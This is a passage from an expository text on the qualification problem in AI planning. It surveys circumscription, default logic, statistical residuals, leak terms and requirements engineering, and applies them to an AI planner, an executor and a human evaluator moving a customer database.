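Unless there is reason to think that something disables action a in situation s, nothing does.

An extension is a set of conclusions that a reasoner reaches by applying as many defaults as it consistently can. When two defaults conflict, applying one blocks the other, so there can be several extensions. A cautious reasoner accepts only the conclusions that appear in every extension.

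McCarthy thought default rules were less general than circumscription. If a program assumes that one block isn't on another unless told otherwise, it can conclude that each block it knows about isn't on A. But it needs a separate default to conclude that nothing is on A, which it must know before moving A.

### Something wrong, without saying what

In 1986, McCarthy used circumscription on a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", which stands for something being wrong without specifying what it is. Thielscher uses it to mend the rule that Robbie the robot's failure contradicted:

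Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s) ≡ (the five earlier conditions) ∧ ¬Ab(Movable(u), s) ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(r)), s)

The last two conditions are new. Ab(Movable(u), s) holds if anything abnormal keeps block u from moving in situation s, and the other holds if anything abnormal has stopped the robot's gripper from working. Both can be written without listing what those abnormal things might be.

Suppose Robbie knows only that block A is on the table and that nothing is on A or B. Minimising Ab, that is, assuming as few abnormalities as the facts permit, he concludes that he can move A onto B. Now somebody tells him that A is glued to the table, and he has this rule:

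GluedToTable(x, s) → Ab(Movable(x), s)

The facts now force an abnormality on A, so he withdraws the conclusion.

If nobody mentions glue and the move fails, Robbie no longer faces a contradiction. He can deduce from the failure that either the block or his gripper is abnormal. McCarthy had wanted a formal language that could refer to "something wrong with the boat", and Ab provides one.

### Robbie glues a block to the table

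This approach breaks down once the robot can cause an obstacle itself. Thielscher shows this by letting Robbie do the gluing, under these rules:

1. Robbie can glue a block to the table if he has glue, the block is on the table with nothing on top, and there is nothing wrong with the glue, the gripper or the block's movability.
2. If he can glue the block and does so, it is stuck to the table afterwards.
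3. If a block is stuck to the table, its movability is abnormal.

At the start, A is on the table, A and B are clear, and Robbie has glue. He glues A to the table and then tries to move it onto B. Since nothing suggests any trouble with the glue or the gripper, anyone would predict that the gluing works and the move fails.

At least one thing has to be abnormal at some point. If nothing were, Robbie could glue A (rule 1), A would stick (rule 2), and A's movability would then be abnormal (rule 3), which contradicts the assumption.

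In the expected course of events, the only abnormality is that A cannot move after the gluing. But if the glue was useless from the start, the gluing fails and Robbie can move A onto B. This course of events also fits every rule and has only one abnormality, the failed gluing.

Logicians call a possible course of events that fits the facts a model. A model is minimal here if no other model has only some of its abnormalities and no new ones. The expected story and the story about useless glue are both minimal, and Thielscher finds two more:

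| The one abnormality | Can Robbie move A at the start? | Does the gluing work? | Can he move A afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can't move after the gluing | yes | yes | no |
| The glue is useless at the start | yes | no | yes |
| The gripper is broken at the start | no | no | yes |
| A can't move at the start | no | no | yes |

Minimising abnormality lets Robbie conclude only what is true in every minimal model, and no column has the same answer in every row. He therefore can't predict that the gluing will work, that it will stop him moving A, or even that he could have moved A beforehand. Thielscher calls the unwanted models anomalous and notes that they leave the robot paralysed.

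Vladimir Lifschitz discovered this fault in 1987, a year after McCarthy published the method. Thielscher's *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) gives a version in which somebody tries to push a potato into a car's tailpipe and then to start the engine. A program that minimises abnormality can avoid concluding that the exhaust is blocked by supposing that the potato was too heavy to lift.

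The database plan has the same structure if the executor locks the old database before copying it, because the lock is a deliberate obstacle that stops other programs from writing. To a planner that only minimises abnormality, a lock that fails for no reason and lets other programs write is no more abnormal than a working lock that blocks their writes. The planner therefore can't conclude that locking the database protects the copy.

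### Assuming away only what has no cause

The models differ in whether anything explains the abnormality. In one, block A is stuck because it was glued, while the other gives no reason why the glue failed. Thielscher remarks that a glued block's immovability is hardly abnormal, since one would normally expect it.

He fixes this by treating an abnormality as an ordinary fact about the world that actions can bring about and that then persists until something changes it. He still assumes by default that nothing is abnormal at the start and that no abnormality arises later without a known action to cause it. Neither default applies to an abnormality that an action does cause.

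Robbie can then reason forwards:

1. By default, the glue, the gripper and block A are all in order at the start.
2. So he can glue A to the table, and it sticks.
3. The sticking causes A's movability to become abnormal.
4. So he can't move A onto B.

No default conflicts with the outcome. There is no longer any reason to suppose that the glue is useless, because no default assumes the absence of the abnormality that this would avoid. Thielscher proves that his axioms for this example have a single extension, which contains all three predictions that the simpler method failed to support. If Robbie moves other blocks for a while and then returns to A, the theory still predicts that A is stuck.

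Yoav Shoham had proposed another method, which rules out earlier abnormalities by default before considering later ones. It gets this kind of example right because the glue being useless would be an earlier abnormality than the block being stuck. Thielscher objects that the method can't handle actions with uncertain outcomes, such as leaving a car in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder".

His own method can. If Robbie leaves the glue open to the air, it may or may not dry out. The defaults don't apply to an abnormality that a known action might have caused, so he can no longer conclude that the glue will work, and he can't conclude that it won't. If he means to use it later, he should keep the lid on.

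Thielscher also covers how Robbie should explain an unexpected failure. If a move fails for no known reason, the block is stuck in one extension and the gripper is broken in another. The designer can rank these explanations, for example by preferring the broken gripper because the manufacturer built the blocks to be movable. If Robbie drops a block, he can first assume it was an accident and try again. If he drops the same block a second time, he should prefer the explanation that it is too slippery to carry. An executor could use the same policy when a copy stops halfway, retrying once and then looking for a lasting cause.

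### Testing the outcome against general constraints

Even with this repair, somebody still has to write the rule that glue makes a block immovable. Ginsberg and Smith thought that rules of this kind would get out of hand. In their example with blocks on a floor, the obvious rule is:

on(x, l) → disabled(move(y, l))

If x is at place l, nobody can move y there. This rule needs an exception when a rod joins blocks A and B into a dumbbell, and that exception needs its own exception when block C is behind B. Such rules have to anticipate each action's side effects. Because side effects can combine, the number of rules can grow exponentially as the domain becomes more complex.

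They first proposed their alternative in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem* (1987). For each action a, the programmer picks out a set Q(a) of general constraints that can block it. The program then tests the action as follows:

1. Set aside the constraints in Q(a).
2. Work out what the world would be like after the action, keeping as many of the old facts as possible.
3. Bring back the constraints in Q(a). If the new situation violates any of them, the action fails and the world stays as it was.

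Write S for the facts and constraints before the action, C(a) for its effects, and W(C, S) for the set of situations that include C and keep as much of S as they consistently can. The permitted outcomes are then:

{V ∈ W(C(a), S − Q(a)) : V ∪ Q(a) is consistent}

If this set is empty, the action fails.

For moving blocks, Q contains just one constraint, that two objects can't be in the same place. Suppose A is at position 1, B is at position 2, and somebody tries to move A to position 2.

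- If nothing connects the blocks, A and B both end up at position 2, so the move fails.
- If a rod connects them, B moves on to position 3 and the move succeeds.
- If C is already at position 3, B and C end up there together, so the move fails.

Ginsberg and Smith add a case in which a pulley connects A and B, so that moving A towards B pulls B towards A. The spot halfway between them is empty, but if A moves there, B arrives too and the move fails. A program that only checked beforehand whether the spot was free would wrongly conclude that the move would succeed.

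With 30 kinds of action and 20 constraints, the programmer has at most 600 decisions to make about which constraints can block which actions. Checking an action that turns out not to be blocked takes almost no work beyond predicting its result. The method can also cover obstacles the programmer never thought of. The constraint that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust covers McCarthy's hawk as well as the potato, provided the program can infer that the exhaust is blocked.

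The programmer also uses Q to settle whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows it out. Suppose the constraint is that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust. If the programmer puts it in Q for starting a car, step 2 produces a running engine with a blocked exhaust, step 3 finds the violation, and the car won't start. If the programmer leaves it out of Q for launching a space shuttle, step 2 applies the constraint and removes the potato, because the engine is running. The programmer therefore has to know in advance whether the engine is strong enough to blow the potato out.

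Which constraints can block an action sometimes depends on the circumstances. In Ginsberg and Smith's household example, the ventilation may be strong enough to blow light objects off the ducts when both are covered. A constraint about airflow might then prevent the robot from placing a light object there but not a heavy one. Ginsberg and Smith allow Q to vary with such facts, but the program then has to prove which constraints apply, which may take up the time the method saved. Other obstacles don't follow from any constraint in the description. If a bookcase is too heavy for the robot and there is no general constraint about heavy objects, the programmer has to list its weight as a precondition. Ginsberg and Smith think that obstacles independent of every constraint are rare.

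Constraints can also concern what is allowed instead of what is possible. For example, a company policy against copying customer records at night doesn't stop the copy from running. *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (Kvarnström and Doherty, 2000) discusses an example from Lin and Reiter about an emperor who permits only one yellow block at a time. A program that treats this rule as a physical obstacle will predict that a robot can't paint a second block yellow, when in fact the robot can do so by breaking the rule. This error may not matter when choosing a plan, since a good plan avoids both impossible and forbidden actions, but it matters when predicting what an executor will do if it ignores the rule.

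### Defaults that change over time or belong to one effect

Kvarnström and Doherty's method gives each action a condition that means the action is enabled, and this condition is true by default. Their logic represents time explicitly, so the condition can become false for a while and then become true again on its own.

In Kvarnström and Doherty's main example, three businessmen try to board a plane. Nothing prevents Erik from boarding, so he boards. Boris has a gun in his pocket, which makes his condition for boarding false. If he got rid of the gun, the condition would return to its default value, true, and he could board. Dimiter is drunk, and airport security may or may not notice. The logic suspends the default for him without making the condition false, so it doesn't determine whether he boards. Kvarnström and Doherty call this a weak qualification, a term that usually means an obstacle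 that lets the action go ahead but spoils its effect.

Suspending a default is useful when there is some reason to doubt it but too little information to predict the outcome. If a plan generator receives notice that engineers may restart the network overnight, it should stop assuming that the copy will succeed, without predicting that it will fail.

Vo and Foo write the assumptions as sentences that a program can reason about. In circumscription and default logic, they observe, the assumptions stay implicit, so a program can rely on one with no record of it. For each effect, their system has a separate assumption that nothing unusual will stop it. In the shooting example, one assumption covers the victim's death and another covers the noise, so learning that the victim wears a bulletproof jacket defeats only the first.

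To decide which assumptions to keep, Vo and Foo draw on a theory of argumentation. A set of assumptions attacks another assumption if, together with the known facts, it implies that the other is false. In one version of the theory, a set is acceptable if it doesn't attack itself and can attack any set that attacks it. Vo and Foo develop their own standard for choosing between conflicting assumptions about actions.

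They criticise Thielscher for attaching his defaults to whether an action is possible instead of to its separate effects. This seems too harsh, because he also has a rule for a slippery block, which Robbie can pick up from its old place but which lands on the table instead of its destination. Still, their system separates effects routinely. For the copy step, it would have one assumption that every record reaches the new server and another that the new copy is still up to date when the users switch over. If a customer changes her address at midnight, only the second assumption fails.

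### What the modeller has to supply

All these methods depend on someone describing the domain well. For Robbie, a modeller has to decide that movability, grippers and glue are the things that can be abnormal, and write the rule that glue causes immovability. Ginsberg and Smith's programmer has to choose the constraints that can block each action, and Kvarnström and Doherty assume they know every reason boarding might fail.

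The choice of predicates matters too. McCarthy noted that a program using circumscription can reach different conclusions about the same blocks depending on whether they are described with "on" or "above". The effect is clearer in his boat example. If the program conjectures that only the things the puzzle mentions exist, it can rule out a bridge, but it must also rule out oars. McCarthy avoided this by counting a lack of oars as one of the things that may be wrong with a boat. The program then conjectures that nothing is wrong with the boat and concludes that it is usable.

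Defaults also don't automatically save a program from having to consider obstacles. Before it applies a default, it has to check that doing so is consistent with the rest of its information. Thielscher concedes that a standard reasoning program does this by excluding every potential obstacle in its description, one by one. A driver starting a car doesn't think of a potato in the tailpipe at all. To work the same way, a program would have to ignore the rules about potatoes until some information made them relevant. Thielscher left the design of such a program to others.

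None of the methods can recognise an obstacle that its language has no way to express. Ab can be true of a server for a reason that no one has a word for, but the program gives up the default only when one of its rules counts something as a reason to. Suppose the disk controller writes an unfamiliar code to its log just before the copy starts. If no rule connects the code with Ab, the program still assumes that the disk is fine, although the code might alarm an engineer. The modeller could add a rule that any unfamiliar code suspends the default, but the program would then stop for harmless codes as well, and would still miss a fault that doesn't produce a code.

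Once an action has failed, a program can do slightly better. Thielscher's 1996 paper allows for failures that none of the abnormalities listed in the program can explain. He calls these failures "miraculous", and his program accepts a miracle only when it has no other explanation. The program can then record that something outside its model happened, but it can't identify what happened or predict whether it will happen again.

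These methods also treat a default as either applying or not, so they don't measure how much doubt builds up when a long plan relies on hundreds of defaults. The same buildup of doubt causes the lottery paradox.

### Puzzles and real life

McCarthy thought that circumscription has different uses in puzzles and in life. He called it a rule of inference in puzzles, because by convention a puzzle contains nothing relevant that it doesn't mention. A solver who concludes that there is no bridge is therefore entitled to be sure of it.

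In real life, where that convention doesn't hold, he called circumscription a rule of conjecture. He suggested that a program that has used it to make a plan could either carry out the plan immediately or look for further facts that might require a change. Looking further makes no sense for a puzzle, which has no more facts to find.

A plan generator that has no record of any program writing to the customer database at night may conclude that none will. The generator has no reason to mention this conclusion if it treats it as an inference. If it treats the conclusion as a conjecture, it can report it to the evaluator, who can ask the company's administrators and may learn that a billing program runs at 3 a.m.

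## Putting a number on what the list leaves out

The default assumption that nothing will interfere with an action doesn't distinguish between a failure once a week and a failure once in a million nights. *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* (Tenenberg and Weber, 1992) proposes that an agent record how often an action succeeds when certain preconditions hold, and use that proportion as its degree of belief that the action will succeed next time.

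They illustrate this with made-up figures for a car. It starts 95% of the time when the driver turns the key, 70% if the weather is also cold, and 90% if it is cold but the antifreeze is extra strong. Default rules handle the cold badly, because a program using them can only conclude that the car will start anyway or that it won't.

If the car starts 95% of the time, everything that stops it accounts for the other 5%. Anyone who accepts this figure and knows that a dead battery always stops the car must also accept that the battery is dead on at most 5% of attempts. The 5% also includes potatoes, hawks and obstacles no one has named, because the driver can record a failure without knowing its cause.

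The residual is the probability that an action fails although every listed precondition holds:

r = 1 − P(success | every listed precondition holds)

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The residual depends on what is on the list. Suppose it is cold on 10% of mornings, and let x be the proportion of other mornings on which the car starts. Then:

0.95 = (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.90 × x)

so x is about 0.978. If the driver adds "the weather is not cold" to the list, the residual falls from 5% to about 2.2%. The original 95% already allowed for cold mornings, in proportion to how often they occur, before the driver thought of them. Tenenberg and Weber's solution to the qualification problem is that a general success rate reflects every obstacle in this way, known or unknown.

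The residual is only part of the risk, because the listed preconditions may not hold. If they hold on 97% of nights and the residual is 1%, the copy succeeds on about 96% of nights (0.97 × 0.99), assuming it can't succeed without them.

### The lottery paradox

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so "this ticket will lose" seems a reasonable default. But if we apply it to every ticket and combine the results, we conclude that no ticket will win, which we know is false. This is the lottery paradox, which Tenenberg and Weber take from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. They argue that it arises because a reasoner can combine defaults without weakening them, even though the probability that they all hold falls as more are combined.

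A program that assumes by default that a car starts when someone turns the key can apply this default to every future day. It can then conclude that the car will always start and that nobody needs jump leads. One repair is to apply defaults only to facts that are certain, but this also blocks reasonable predictions just two steps ahead. Yoav Shoham suggested limiting how many times a program may use a default in a chain. Tenenberg and Weber object that for a car battery, no particular limit is more reasonable than any other. Success rates avoid the problem. If the car starts on 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it starts twice running with probability 0.95 × 0.95, about 90%, and three times running with probability about 86%.

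The paradox also affects ordinary knowledge, as *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* (Poole, 1989) illustrates with birds. Emus are exceptional because they can't fly, hummingbirds because of their size, and sandpipers because they nest on the ground. If every species is exceptional in some way, a program that assumes a bird called Tweety is normal in every respect rules out every species Tweety could be. A cautious program then can't even conclude that Tweety flies.

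Poole proved that no system of default reasoning can have all four of these properties:

1. If "birds fly" is a default, and the system knows only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies.
2. If it concludes two things separately, it also concludes that both are true.
3. It can represent the fact that at least one of several things is true without specifying which, and it allows any defaults that don't directly conflict.
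4. It never concludes anything it knows to be false.

Suppose the executor copies the database in twenty batches. Each batch succeeds by default, but the company knows from experience that at least one fails every time. Property 3 lets the system represent both facts. The system then concludes that each batch will succeed (property 1) and that they all will (property 2), which violates property 4.

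Circumscription gives up property 1, so here it can't conclude that any particular batch will succeed. Many systems based on probability give up property 2. If exactly one batch fails each night, and each is equally likely to fail, such a system can assign every batch a 95% chance of success and still rule out all of them succeeding. Giving up property 2 suits an evaluator better, because being satisfied with each step of a plan isn't enough reason to be satisfied with the whole plan.

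Poole also shows why it helps to make assumptions explicit. Suppose we remember that Matt has a broken arm, but not which one. A program that doesn't keep track of its assumptions can conclude that his left arm is usable, because nothing shows that it is broken, and then conclude the same about his right arm. If the program commits to "his left arm is not broken" when it draws the first conclusion, it can't draw the second. Similarly, a plan generator may rely on each of two backup disks after being told that one is faulty. If it writes down its assumptions that the first disk works and that the second disk works, an evaluator can see that they can't both be true.

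### Twenty steps and one shared premise

If a plan has n independent steps, each with residual r, and all the listed preconditions hold, the probability that every step succeeds is (1 − r)ⁿ. For twenty steps with a residual of 1% each, that is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The plan fails almost one time in five, although every step looks safe. For it to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

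Steps are independent if learning how some of them turned out doesn't change the probability that another will succeed. Suppose the executor logs in to the old server with the same password for all twenty batches, and a batch fails only when the password has expired, which happens on 1% of nights. Each batch still has a residual of 1%, but they all fail on the same nights, so the whole copy succeeds on 99% of nights. If each batch failed on 1% of nights but no two ever failed on the same night, there would be a failure on 20% of nights, and the whole copy would succeed on only 80%. An evaluator who knows just the individual residuals can conclude only that the whole copy's probability of success is between 80% and 99%.

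If the evaluator learns that the password expired this afternoon, the probability that the copy will succeed tonight is zero. One false premise makes all twenty steps fail, and multiplying their residuals does not show that this can happen.

In the password example, the shared premise makes the plan fail less often than the calculation for independent steps suggests. A shared premise is more dangerous when one step is supposed to catch another's failures. Suppose the copy is bad on 1% of nights and the comparison in step 2 misses 1% of bad copies. If the two are independent, the company deletes its only good copy on one night in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the bad copies occur because the disk controller reports records as stored when they are only in its temporary memory. If the comparison reads from that same memory, it misses all of these. The probability becomes:

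0.005 + (0.005 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

That is one night in 200, about fifty times the earlier figure. Both steps relied on the premise that the disk holds whatever the controller reports as stored.

Heckerman and Horvitz argue in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that beliefs held with certainty are more modular than uncertain ones. A program that treats two facts as certain can combine them without considering where they came from. If it assigns each a probability of only 99%, it must also consider whether the same thing could make both false.

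### The leak term

When steps fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, that suggests they share a premise. Henrion's *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (1987) describes a similar discovery, made while he and a plant pathologist were modeling root disorders in apple trees. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each effect given its causes. The pathologist first treated cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as independent once the weather records were known. He later decided that they weren't, because both depended on whether the region had actually suffered cold stress, which no one could observe directly. Adding cold stress to the network as a hidden variable restored independence.

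Henrion also needed a way to represent causes that he and the pathologist had left out. He started from a rule called the noisy-OR, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose an effect has several possible causes, and each one that is present produces it with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The effect is absent only if all of them fail to produce it, so:

P(effect) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

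where ∏ means "multiply together for every cause that is present". With n causes, the modeller needs n probabilities instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. But if no listed cause is present, the formula gives zero.

Henrion remarks that such a network is never complete. He therefore added a base rate p₀ for "all other causes", which later writers call the leak. If pᵢ is now the probability of the effect when cause i is the only listed cause present, the formula becomes:

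P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) ∏ (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀)

The pathologist's estimate for each cause already includes the chance that something unlisted produces the effect. Dividing by 1 − p₀ avoids counting that chance again with every cause.

One of the effects in Henrion's network is late growth, which makes a tree vulnerable to cold. Its probability is 0.1 when no listed cause is present, 0.6 after only a warm autumn, and 0.8 after only late pruning. After both, the formula gives:

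1 − 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × (0.2/0.9) ≈ 0.91

The pathologist's direct estimate had been 0.9.

If the effect is "the copy fails" and the causes are the listed obstacles, then p₀ is the residual. Like McCarthy's predicate Ab, the leak stands for an unspecified problem, but the leak also has a probability.

Removing a cause from the network makes the leak larger. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (1994), built a medical network with 448 nodes and wrote software for working on part of it at a time. When someone leaves a disease out of that part, the software increases the leak to account for that disease.

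The same calculation works for a plan. Suppose "the network does not restart tonight" is on the list and the residual is 1%. The network restarts on 2% of nights, independently of other obstacles, and a restart stops the copy half the time. If the plan generator removes this condition from the list, the residual becomes:

1 − (0.99 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.02

The residual has doubled, although the plan is exactly as likely to fail as before.

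The leak also helps explain a failure. If the copy fails, a restart and an unlisted cause are about equally likely explanations. If the logs rule out a restart, the program can conclude that the cause is unlisted. With a leak of zero, it would have no explanation left, which is how Robbie the robot ended up with a contradiction when his block wouldn't move. Henrion warns that a probability of 0 or 1 can give drastically different results from 0.01 or 0.99.

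### McCarthy's objection to probabilities

In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy rejected probabilities as a substitute for non-monotonic reasoning. Some people had suggested that the program could ignore the possibility of a bridge because a bridge is improbable. He replied that the puzzle's situation, with its peculiar cannibals, can't be regarded as having a probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation.

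He thought it more important that we picture the normal crossing, with no bridge and no sea monster, before we consider those possibilities. To assign probabilities we need a sample space, a set of possible outcomes to divide them among, and we usually don't introduce one that includes bridges and monsters. So however much we know about probabilities, we still need a way to arrive at the normal picture.

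Tenenberg and Weber's method partly answers this, because the driver only has to record success or failure, and she can notice that the car hasn't started without having thought of a potato. Russell and Norvig make the same point about a burglar alarm in the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning*. A neighbour, John, telephones 90% of the time when the alarm sounds. The other 10% covers the times when he is out to lunch, on holiday or temporarily deaf, or when a helicopter is passing, but nobody has to list these possibilities to estimate the figure.

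But McCarthy is right that somebody has to think of crossing by boat, and of checking for oars, before looking up how often such crossings succeed. A planner can use defaults to arrive at a plan and a residual to decide how much to trust it.

His point about the peculiar cannibals is harder to answer. There are no records of missionaries crossing rivers with cannibals, although there are plenty of records of people crossing in rowing boats. Whether those are relevant depends on what the planner counts as a similar case.

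### Which past cases count

Tonight's copy belongs to many classes: overnight copies, copies of customer databases, copies to this model of server and copies by this executor. Each class may have a different success rate, and the problem of choosing among them is called the reference class problem.

Tenenberg and Weber follow Kyburg in preferring the narrowest class that the case is known to belong to. They express success rates as ranges because an agent may not know the exact figure. In their example, the car starts 95–97% of the time when the driver turns the key. With a potato in the tailpipe, the rate falls to 0–10%, but if the car also has a twin exhaust, it rises to 80–90%. Each exception defines a narrower class, which accommodates the exceptions to exceptions that had worried Ginsberg and Smith.

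A class with no records has a range of 0–100%, which is uninformative, so Tenenberg and Weber use a broader class instead. For example, if 90–95% of birds fly and there are no figures for speckled nuthatches, they use the range for birds. More generally, a narrower class takes priority only if its range is at least as informative as the broader one's.

This is sensible for nuthatches, but it can go badly wrong. Tenenberg and Weber note that if the range for cars with a potato in the tailpipe were 10–98%, their rule would select the original 95–97%. A driver who knew about the potato would then be as confident as one who didn't. The records are too vague to show how much a potato matters, but that is no reason to think it doesn't matter. For the company's first copy to a new kind of server, an evaluator following this rule would use the success rate for the old kind, even if there were good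 reason to expect trouble.

They also consider the objection that an agent can't have statistics for everything. They reply that statistics for broad classes are still informative, and that an agent can ignore differences that don't affect the outcome, such as what the driver ate for breakfast. This works if the agent knows which differences those are. If the company replaces the AI model that acts as executor, perhaps nobody will know whether the old executor's success rate still applies.

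For an action that nobody has tried before, the plan generator can report a wide range and name the class it came from. It may be able to split the action into parts that people have done before, but it then has to consider whether those parts share a premise. The company can also create some records by rehearsing, for example by copying the database to the new server several times before switching anyone over. It takes many rehearsals to support a small residual. A step that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of succeeding 30 times in a row, and ruling out a residual of 1% with the same confidence takes more than 300 successes in a row. Without records or rehearsals, someone has to guess, and people tend to underestimate causes that nobody has listed for them.

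### A plan with a residual attached

Suppose the evaluator has two plans for moving the database. The first lists twelve assumptions and has a residual of 5%, while the second lists three and has a residual of 1%. The second plan is safer, provided that its three assumptions are at least as likely to hold as the other plan's twelve, even though the first might look more careful from the lists alone.

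A residual also helps the evaluator decide when to stop asking for more assumptions. If a failed move costs the company £10,000, a residual of 1% costs it £100 a night on average, so an extra check that halves the residual is worth up to £50 a night. McCarthy's dunce could still think of another obstacle, but the evaluator would have a reason to stop once checking for it would cost more than it saved.

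The residual doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A 1% chance of failure could mean that the copy stops with an error message, which may only delay the company by a night, or that it loses records without anyone noticing, which could be a disaster once the executor deletes the old copy. Unlike a statement such as "nobody writes to the old database during the copy", the residual also gives the evaluator nothing to check in the afternoon and the executor nothing to watch for at night.

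An average residual can also hide large differences between nights. Suppose a billing program runs one night in thirty and ruins the copy on 30% of those nights, and nothing goes wrong on the others. The average residual is 1%. An evaluator who sees only that figure will approve the plan on billing night, when the risk is 30%. If the plan states that the billing program must not be running, the evaluator can check the calendar and postpone the move by a day.

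## Which premises are worth declaring

The database plan depends on hundreds of premises, including the one about the billing program. An evaluator who had to read them all would probably skim and might miss that one, so the plan generator has to choose which premises to state.

### Facts, behaviour, permission and meaning

A plan's premises differ in who can check them and when. Some are present facts, such as "last night's backup restores", which somebody can test in the afternoon.

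Other premises concern how people and systems will behave, such as "nobody writes to the old database after 01:00". The evaluator can only ask the administrators what normally runs at that hour.

A plan also depends on permission. If the company has promised to keep its customers' records in the country and the new server is abroad, copying the records there breaks that promise, even though the copy runs normally and the comparison shows no differences.

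The plan generator also had to interpret its instruction to have the customer database on the new server by morning. It assumed that it could delete the old copy and that nobody needed the old server's log of who had changed which record. If the auditors need that log, the result will be wrong even if every step succeeds. The person who gave the instruction can usually say at once whether such an assumption is right, and perhaps nobody else can.

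The executor can find many errors about facts and behaviour by testing the disk or watching for writes. It can't find a mistake about permission or meaning this way, because all the steps still work. Unless somebody raises the matter beforehand, the company may discover the mistake only after the executor has deleted the old copy.

### Assumptions about the world and requirements on the system

Before deciding whether to state a premise, the plan generator has to know whether it is a premise at all or something the executor is supposed to bring about. Software engineers have the same difficulty when they write down what a customer wants. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

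- The requirement R is the condition in the world that the customer wants.
- The environment assertion E describes what is true of the world regardless of what the machine does.
- The specification S describes what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world.

They should be related like this:

E, S ⊢ R

The requirement must follow from the environment assertion and the specification, without any further knowledge of the world. Jackson developed this distinction with fellow computer scientist Pamela Zave, and they set it out in their paper of the same year, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*.

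In one of Jackson's examples, the customer wants a rising lift to stop at the right floor. A sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. These facts belong to E. If the software switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car run on for 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips, although the software did exactly what S required.

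The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students taken from the joint paper, says E statements describe the environment "as it would be without or in spite of the machine". The plan generator can use this test to sort its own sentences. "Last night's backup restores" is an assumption, because whether it is true doesn't depend on the executor running. "The executor compares every record before deleting anything" is a requirement on the executor.

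Many sentences in a plan could be read as either a prediction or a commitment. "The old database will be idle from 01:00" might mean that nothing usually runs then, in which case the evaluator should ask the administrators. It might instead mean that the executor will lock the database, in which case the evaluator should look for a step that does so. If the plan generator means the first and the evaluator understands the second, nobody will check with the administrators or lock the database. The four-step plan has no locking step, so the generator should write "we expect no writes after 01:00, and the plan does not lock the database".

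Jackson also points out that a machine takes part in only some of the events that matter. The lift's computer can detect the sensor coming on, but not a passenger getting tired of waiting and leaving. Likewise, the executor can read the server's record of writes, but it can't detect that the finance director objects to the move.

He recognised that E is never quite exact, because any general statement about the world may have unlimited exceptions. McCarthy's difficulty with boats therefore comes up in ordinary software projects too.

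### When p × d × L exceeds c

Stating a premise costs the evaluator some time, and may prevent a loss. To compare the two, let:

- p be the chance that the premise is false at some point while the plan depends on it
- d be the chance that, if it is false, stating it gets the error caught when it would otherwise be missed
- L be the average loss that catching the error avoids
- c be the cost of reading and checking the premise

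If the premise is true, stating it costs c and prevents nothing. If it is false, stating it also saves L with probability d. The average saving is therefore p × d × L, and the premise is worth declaring when:

p × d × L > c

The table applies this test to the database plan. The figures are invented, and the hours are hours of staff time.

| Premise | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
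| Nobody writes to the old database after 01:00 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 40 hours | 1.2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Last night's backup restores | 0.02 | 0.9 | 400 hours | 7.2 hours | 2 hours |
| Nobody needs the old log of changes | 0.05 | 0.9 | 100 hours | 4.5 hours | 1 minute |
| The new server has enough disk space | 0.05 | 0.001 | 10 hours | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| No meteorite hits the server | 10⁻¹² | 0 | 40,000 hours | 0 | 5 seconds |

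For the premise about writes, suppose the executor collects the evening's last changes at 01:00. If a customer updates her address after that, the new copy may not include the update, and step 4 deletes the only record of it. Staff would need about 40 hours to find and re-enter such changes. Calling the administrators takes 15 minutes, but they may not know about every program that writes at night, so d is only 0.6.

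The 400-hour loss from a faulty backup is an average. Losing every customer record might cost 40,000 hours, but a faulty backup does no harm unless something else destroys the records. If that happens on 1% of moves, the average loss is 0.01 × 40,000 = 400 hours. Someone who entered the full 40,000-hour loss would get 720 hours instead of 7.2, and would approve almost any amount of checking.

Disk space fails the test even though a shortage would stop the move. Suppose the tool that schedules the copy compares its size with the free space in the afternoon and rejects any copy that won't fit. The tool would then catch a shortage whether or not the plan mentions disk space, so d is close to zero. If the tool didn't check, d would be much higher and the premise would be worth stating.

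For the meteorite, d is zero because the evaluator has no way to find out. Even if d were 1, the average saving would be about 1/7,000 of a second, less time than it takes to read the line.

Declaring the premise about the log saves by far the most time for the attention it takes. It saves 4.5 hours on average, and the evaluator can check it in a minute because they either know the answer or know whom to ask. Premises about permission and meaning are often this quick to check, and d tends to be high for them because the executor can't discover such mistakes during the night.

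The term c should also include how a longer list affects the evaluator's attention. Suppose the plan generator adds twenty trivial premises, and the chance of catching a bad backup falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because the evaluator reads less carefully. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 400 = 0.8 hours, although reading the twenty lines takes less than two minutes.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

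Military planners worked out a related method around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how RAND, an American research institute, helped the US Army examine plans reaching up to 30 years ahead. The planners looked for assumptions that were both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.

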